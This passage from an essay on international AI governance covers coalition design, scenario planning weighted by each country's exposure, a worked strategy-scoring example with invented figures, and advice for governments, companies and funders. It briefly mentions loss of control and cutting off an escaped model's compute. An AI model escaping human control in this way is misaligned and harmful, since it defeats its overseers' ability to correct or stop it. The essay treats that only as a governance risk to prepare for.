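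Cihon and colleagues discuss splitting a large treaty into separate agreements so that powerful countries can ratify at least some. A country that rejects limits on autonomous weapons might still accept a common standard for testing them. Southeast Asian governments are considering a similar approach to economic integration. The Lowy Institute's *Pathfinding lets Singapore lead on economic security without dividing ASEAN* (2026) suggests that progress may depend on willing members moving first.

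Countries outside an agreement need a reason to join. Members could tie market access to certification, but a small group has too little trade to make that attractive. Sharing test results can work with fewer members. Suppose membership costs a country $3 million a year in testers and legal work, and each other member's test results save it $1 million a year. Four founders would break even, because each would receive results from three others. If a fifth country joined, all five would gain $1 million a year. If only two countries were willing to start, the richer one could cover part of the other's costs until enough others had joined.

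The members also have to choose which benefits to keep for themselves. It would be wiser to share warnings about software flaws with every country and reserve shared testing staff, time on public computers and votes on standards for members. If outsiders didn't get the warnings, attackers could hack computers in their countries and use them against the members. Yearly benefits would also give members a reason to stay, unlike a single payment for joining.

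Entry criteria also matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coalition of democracies that would keep critical supply chains among allies. The Lowy Institute's September essay objects that nobody agrees which countries count as democracies, and asks whether Turkey and India would qualify. A coalition that wants to reduce accidents could instead admit any government that reports incidents on time and lets other members check its tests. China could then join, which some founders would dislike, but a safety coalition that excluded the second-largest AI developer on principle would lose much of its purpose.

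The United States and China are already recruiting countries into rival AI groups. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry*, Aqil (2026) describes Southeast Asian governments as caught between the American-led Pax Silica initiative and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Turobov and colleagues find that ASEAN has tried to work with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once. Working with both sides helps safety work, because a government in both groups can pass on incident reports that the two sides would not send each other directly. If either group demanded exclusive membership, a country such as Indonesia would have to choose, and one side would lose a source of warnings.

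## Choosing a strategy when several scenarios are real at once

A government can join several AI groups, but it has to divide one budget among developing common rules, protecting its own hospitals and banks, and addressing dangers that start in countries that will never sign an agreement. AI strategists usually approach such choices through scenario planning, which tests a strategy against several plausible futures. The method assumes that one of those futures will happen, so it needs changes when countries experience different ones in the same year.

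### How AI strategists use scenarios

Convergence Analysis's *AI Clarity* programme first explores scenarios and then evaluates strategies across them. Each scenario combines particular values of "strategic parameters", features of the world that strongly affect which strategy is best. For example, one grid combines three AGI timelines (about five years away, about 20 years away, or no major change) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios.

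Parameters interact, so they have to be considered together. Most people worried about AI safety would rather have 20 years to prepare than five, but if making AI safe turned out to be easy, some would want its benefits sooner. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Hua and Belfield, who studied EU competition law, had five parameters and 486 combinations, so they tested the law against each parameter separately and missed most of the interactions. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used software to group the answers into four scenarios, so the scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

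Most proposals for governing advanced AI lean towards one of three strategies. In cooperative development, governments use national laws and treaties to keep trustworthy developers ahead, and many safe systems defend against dangerous ones. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies races to build advanced AI first and uses its lead to control the technology. In a global moratorium, governments halt development of AI above some level of capability until researchers know how to make it safe.

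The choice depends largely on how hard alignment is and how much time remains. If alignment is easy and decades remain, cooperative development has the fewest drawbacks. If alignment is easy but AGI is less than five years away, there may not be time to build institutions, and the case for racing gets stronger. If alignment is very hard, winning the race doesn't help because the winner can't control what it has built, and a moratorium looks best unless there is a lot of time. Some strategies are also easier to abandon than others. A government can tighten cooperative rules until they amount to a moratorium, but after years of racing it will struggle to persuade its rivals that it wants to cooperate.

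The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sorts about 400 research questions under four scenarios and rates the danger in each.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
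| US National Project | The US government races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back rivals' AI by threatening to sabotage it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The institute expects loss of control by default if superintelligence comes soon, so people who worry less about alignment would fill in the table differently. But its approach, like the other two, is about which future will come.

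### Probabilities and shares of exposure

Some unknowns are the same for every country. The difficulty of alignment is one, and a planner who doesn't know it can only assign probabilities. Other unknowns vary by country, such as how strict the rules are, how widely people use AI and whether the government cooperates, so they can take several values at once. If the EU regulates AI strictly and other countries don't, it makes no sense to assign a probability to "the world" regulating it strictly.

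For these parameters, a planner needs each group of countries' share of exposure, meaning how much of the harm or benefit at stake depends on that group. Kenya's government, for example, might use the share of expected AI damage to Kenyans that starts in each group.

Some existing scenarios could happen in different countries at the same time. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the British Government Office for Science describes five scenarios and expects the real future to include elements of each. Two of them, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, assume similar technical progress. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks and labour markets adapt. In the second, AI pushes people out of most tasks and most of the profits go overseas, where they could help pay for a boom in another country.

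The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, which have 512 combinations. One parameter is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. Grouping countries by how their risks reach the planner is more practical than answering such questions separately for each region, because even nine scenarios in each of three regions make 729 combinations.

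The arithmetic is the same whether a scenario's weight is its probability or its share of a government's exposure, but the consequences differ. If there is a 20% chance that the whole world will adopt common rules, a strategy that needs them might succeed completely. If countries with common rules make up 20% of a government's exposure, the same strategy is sure to fail for the other 80%. Waiting also helps less when scenarios coexist, because planners may learn how hard alignment is without countries becoming more alike. But a planner can often see today which scenario a country is in and plan for it, which isn't possible with futures that haven't happened.

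A mixture of scenarios can be worse than any one of them. In the institute's ratings, a US National Project carries a low risk of misuse because the government guards its models. If other countries kept a light touch and their companies published equally capable models, criminals would use those. Taking the worse of the two scenarios' ratings for each of the four dangers gives "high" every time, which neither scenario has by itself. That is probably too pessimistic, since a successful American project might stop the others from publishing, but it shows why averaging the ratings would mislead.

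### A worked example

Suppose a government sorts foreign countries into three groups. Partners with common rules account for 20% of its exposure to AI harm, countries whose harms mostly stay at home for 30%, and countries whose harms spread for 50%. It is considering three strategies:

- "Harmonise first" puts most of its effort into agreeing on common rules.
- "Home safeguards only" regulates how its own companies build and use AI.
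- A layered approach combines basic home safeguards with narrow agreements on the worst dangers, warning channels and preparation for attacks from abroad.

The table scores each strategy from 0 to 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Strategy | Partners with common rules (20%) | Harms stay home (30%) | Harms spread (50%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonise first | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Home safeguards only | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4.4 |
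| Layered approach | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Best strategy for each group | 10 | 9 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Best strategy for each group, minus the cost of running three policies | | | | 5.7 |

The layered approach totals 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.0. It is the best strategy for only one of the three groups but does tolerably well with all of them. A foreign ministry that thinks mainly about its closest partners would choose to harmonise first, which has the highest single score in the table but the lowest total.

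Choosing a strategy for each group scores 7.2, but it needs more negotiators, more inspectors and companies that can cope with different rules. If those demands lower the score by 1.5 points, it falls to 5.7, below the layered approach's 6.0. Separate policies are therefore worth having only if the deduction is less than 1.2 points. A simpler compromise is to harmonise with partners and use the layered approach everywhere else, which scores 6.6 before any deduction. That makes sense if running the second policy lowers the score by less than 0.6 points. The EU has enough officials to consider this compromise, but a ministry with two AI specialists probably doesn't.

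The totals are a fair comparison only if harms add up. If the danger is a weakest-link problem, the government should compare the lowest score in each row. On that measure, harmonising first scores 2, home safeguards 1 and the layered approach 5. Choosing group by group also scores 5, so it costs more than the layered approach without scoring higher.

The best strategy can also change as countries change. If partners' share of exposure grew and the other two groups kept their relative sizes, harmonising first would become better than the layered approach once partners made up about 53% of exposure. Home safeguards would become better than the layered approach once countries whose harms stay within their borders made up about 61%.

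Future shares are uncertain, so probabilities return at this stage. If *p<sub>f</sub>* is the probability of future *f*, *w<sub>gf</sub>* is the share of exposure to group *g* in that future, and *u<sub>sg</sub>* is the score of strategy *s* with that group, then the strategy's value is

*V<sub>s</sub>* = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *p<sub>f</sub>* Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *w<sub>gf</sub>* *u<sub>sg</sub>*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that rapid AI progress will change the shares to 10%, 10% and 80%. Harmonising first then has an expected score of 3.6, home safeguards 3.8 and the layered approach 5.8. The ranking stays the same, so in this example the government doesn't need a better forecast before it chooses.

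Real governments wouldn't have such neat scores. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) avoids forecasting altogether. It lists capabilities a government might need in a crisis, such as shutting down a model, and checks each one against a varied set of AI disasters. The government can then apply whichever decision rule it prefers, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, those that nothing else could replace, or those that matter only in the worst cases.

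In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. One exception was the rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model met it in 32%. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, so the ranking is more a demonstration of the method than a finding. Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove bias, because the choice of scenarios then determines the weighting. Of 15 American national planning scenarios from the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards it.

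Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing countries as a next step. Governments might all need to take the same actions, but not all of them can. For example, cutting off an escaped model's compute is easier for the country that hosts the data centre. Allies could also share scenarios without revealing secrets, since the scenarios come from published sources.

### Learning from different policies

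Countries with different rules can learn from each other's successes and mistakes. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), six kinds of arrangement recur among the twenty jurisdictions. South Korea has one general AI law with detailed rules under it. The United Kingdom and Australia divide their rules among many lesser instruments. Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have binding rules for particular sectors and voluntary ones for AI in general, while Chile and Nigeria each have a single proposal and nothing in force.

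When countries try different policies, it is more likely that at least one finds a good policy, and also that at least one fails badly. Suppose six countries each need a new policy, and any policy has a 20% chance of working very well and a 5% chance of failing badly. If all six adopt the same policy, the chance that it works very well is 20%. If each tries its own and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works very well is 1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%, and the other countries can copy it. The chance that at least one fails badly also rises, from 5% to 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%.

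Variety in national policy works well when a harm stays within one country. The average number of countries with a bad failure is 0.3 with or without variety, and a country that fails alone has five neighbours able to help. But if a harm reaches every country, variety makes a disaster about five times as likely. Countries can therefore safely experiment with rules on AI in hiring or schools, but they need a common minimum standard for experiments that could release a dangerous system.

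The benefit of countries trying different policies depends on being able to tell which policy worked. Suppose reported AI incidents rise from 100 to 130 a year in a country that passes a new law, and from 80 to 120 in a similar country without one. At the second country's growth rate, the first might have had 150 incidents without the law, so the law may have prevented 20. But a law that requires reporting also raises the number of reports, which would hide some of its benefit. Governments could reduce this problem by first agreeing on what counts as an incident, then collecting figures for a year before any law changes.

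Evidence may also arrive too late. If a country takes three years to evaluate a law, the results will describe the law's effect on models that few people still use. Testing for that long is probably worthwhile for rules about how institutions behave, such as who must approve an AI-assisted decision on welfare payments, but not for rules that depend on what a particular generation of models can do.

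### Signs that the plan should change

The American research organisation RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separates investments that help under almost any timeline, such as expertise in testing models, from strategies that make sense only if AGI comes soon, or only if it comes late. It recommends deciding in advance which signs would make a government reconsider those strategies.

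RAND also advises against "trip wires" that trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests that researchers expected to stay challenging for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people dispute whether a model has crossed them. When a sign appears, officials should therefore have to review the plan by a set date, but their response should not be fixed in advance.

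A demonstration anywhere that a model can break into a power grid is a warning to all governments, so RAND would tie security policy to demonstrated capabilities. Job losses may appear in Manila years before they do in Lisbon, so RAND would tie help for workers to the losses observed in each country. Governments still have to set up the systems for paying benefits before job losses appear, because that takes years.

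The table applies this to the worked example. The thresholds in the third and fourth rows come from the Centre for Future Generations, and the one in the last row from RAND. The responses are judgements.

| Early sign | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Partners with common rules make up more than half of exposure | Whether to put harmonisation first |
| A country whose harms stayed home starts publishing models that can attack foreign systems | Which group it belongs to, and whether to offer it a narrow deal |
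| One developer is at least a year ahead of all others | Whether a single leader may soon decide the outcome |
| At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, China and the EU, agree to binding limits on advanced AI | Whether to move staff from emergency planning to checking compliance |
| AI systems automate more than half of AI research | Every timetable that assumes years of warning |

RAND's other example of a sign is an AI system that can, without help, complete software projects lasting several weeks. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that by February 2026 the best models could succeed at 12-hour tasks about half the time. If that length doubles every 5.5 months, the pace Mozilla gives for closed models, it will pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about May 2027. A government that has chosen this sign should decide well before then who will carry out the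 review.

Public expectations can also change a country's path before the technology does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by people expecting a technological singularity. Strikes, panic or a sudden political backlash could come years before AI replaces most jobs, and only in some countries. A government that tracks only AI test scores would miss them.

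Forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. RAND's example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving and became a schedule that chip companies worked to meet. Scenarios could have a similar effect. If Washington publicly plans for a race, Beijing has a reason to start one, which makes a race more likely.

### Advice for different actors

For the United States and China, the most dangerous developers are at home, so domestic rules on testing and security would also reduce much of the risk those developers pose to other countries. On the example's scale, home safeguards in these two countries would score far more than 1 against harms that spread. Their governments should also prefer steps they can reverse, such as starting with cooperation, because racing first makes it harder to cooperate later. RAND acknowledges that badly designed rules can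 favour large companies and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. That is a reason to begin with testing and expertise, which are useful even if AGI comes late.

A middle power is a country with substantial industry and institutions but no frontier developer. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes three scenarios such a country might face. If the great powers treat AI as a weapon and restrict access to it, a middle power needs a patron, and has to be hard to replace and good at keeping secrets. If they sell AI as they would oil, it mainly needs income to buy it. In the third scenario, which Leicht considers the hardest, the United States restricts its best models while China offers cheaper ones to everyone. The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the spread of Chinese open-weight models looked a lot like this third scenario.

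*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes four options that suit different scenarios: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing resources with other middle powers, or hedging by using AI from several countries. Chatham House, which published the paper, calls alignment the most coherent path for many middle powers because it brings guaranteed access and lower costs. But Britain, a close American ally, was reportedly refused an exemption in June, so the guarantee may be weaker than it appears. Hedging costs more in ordinary years but is valuable in years like 2026.

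Middle powers can't outspend the leaders in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that five American companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where control matters more than price. Planning costs far less. Canada's Privy Council Office spent one day in 2025 on a scenario exercise with the think tank CIGI, whose report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately.

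An AI company's preferred strategy depends on how it measures its exposure. Suppose it earns 60% of its revenue from partners with common rules, 30% from countries whose harms stay within their borders and 10% from countries whose harms spread abroad. With the scores above, backing harmonisation scores 7.1 and the layered approach 6.8, which may partly explain why some companies lobby for uniform laws. If the company instead counted the people its models could hurt, many of whom aren't its customers, the third group would get more weight and the layered approach would score higher. A reasonable policy is to apply the same protections against serious misuse everywhere and adapt labels and consumer rules to each country.

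Companies also make plans that depend on their rivals. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on its competitors taking verifiable measures. This protects a careful company from losing its position to a careless one. But if every company sets the same condition and nobody can verify the others' measures, none of them will slow down. Governments and independent testers could break the deadlock by verifying those measures.

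Funders of safety work can easily treat regions differently, because they can give grants to local organisations and don't need one law that fits every region. Where a government has no interest in AI safety, they can support work that serves the government's other goals. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests crisis preparedness, better monitoring of AI, and AI-assisted vaccine research, which could also protect against engineered pathogens. Funders are also well placed to pay for shared incident records and comparisons of national policies, which governments have little reason to fund for each other.

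### Whether effort should go only to the countries that decide the outcome

Many people who worry about extinction would object that this spreads effort too thinly. The United States and China train nearly all frontier models, so money or careers spent elsewhere might be wasted. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues reflects this view of power: it makes the two countries the first members of its governing council and states a preference for few parties.

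A funder who cares only about loss of control should spend most of its money on the two leading countries and the few countries that can influence them. Suppose the two leaders account for 90% of the risk and all other countries for 10%. A grant that cuts the leaders' risk by 0.01% lowers the total by 0.009%. To do as well elsewhere, the grant would have to cut the other countries' risk by 0.09%, which is nine times as much in proportion. Some projects may manage this, because Washington is crowded with lobbyists and a small country's ministry may have nobody working on the subject, but most probably won't.

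Some countries outside the two leaders have influence over them. The Dutch government has influence over ASML, whose machines the leaders need. A commenter on *Argument against impact*, a forum post about the EU's relevance, suspected that this influence may fade because the great powers are trying to depend less on each other's chip industries, which is an argument for using it soon. Scher and colleagues want assurance that nobody else is advancing towards superintelligence, and the two leaders can't get that without the cooperation of other countries that host large data centres.

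The objection is much weaker for other harms. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to steer American and Chinese development and instead help AI deployment go well in their own countries, because that work is neglected and within reach. Most of the world's hospitals, courts and call centres are outside the United States and China. If 80% of the damage from hacking fell on the rest of the world, a grant that cut the damage there by 1% would prevent as much harm as one that cut the damage in the United States and China by 4%.

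Leicht may go too far in treating leverage over the leaders as hopeless. A middle power can influence them somewhat through its purchases, test results and chip machinery, and a government that does so can usually still secure its own hospitals. But people can't always shift their effort between countries. A Kenyan health official can't move her working hours to Washington, so she mostly chooses which dangers to prepare for first. An American funder can choose between countries, but can't approve a Kenyan hospital's security budget.
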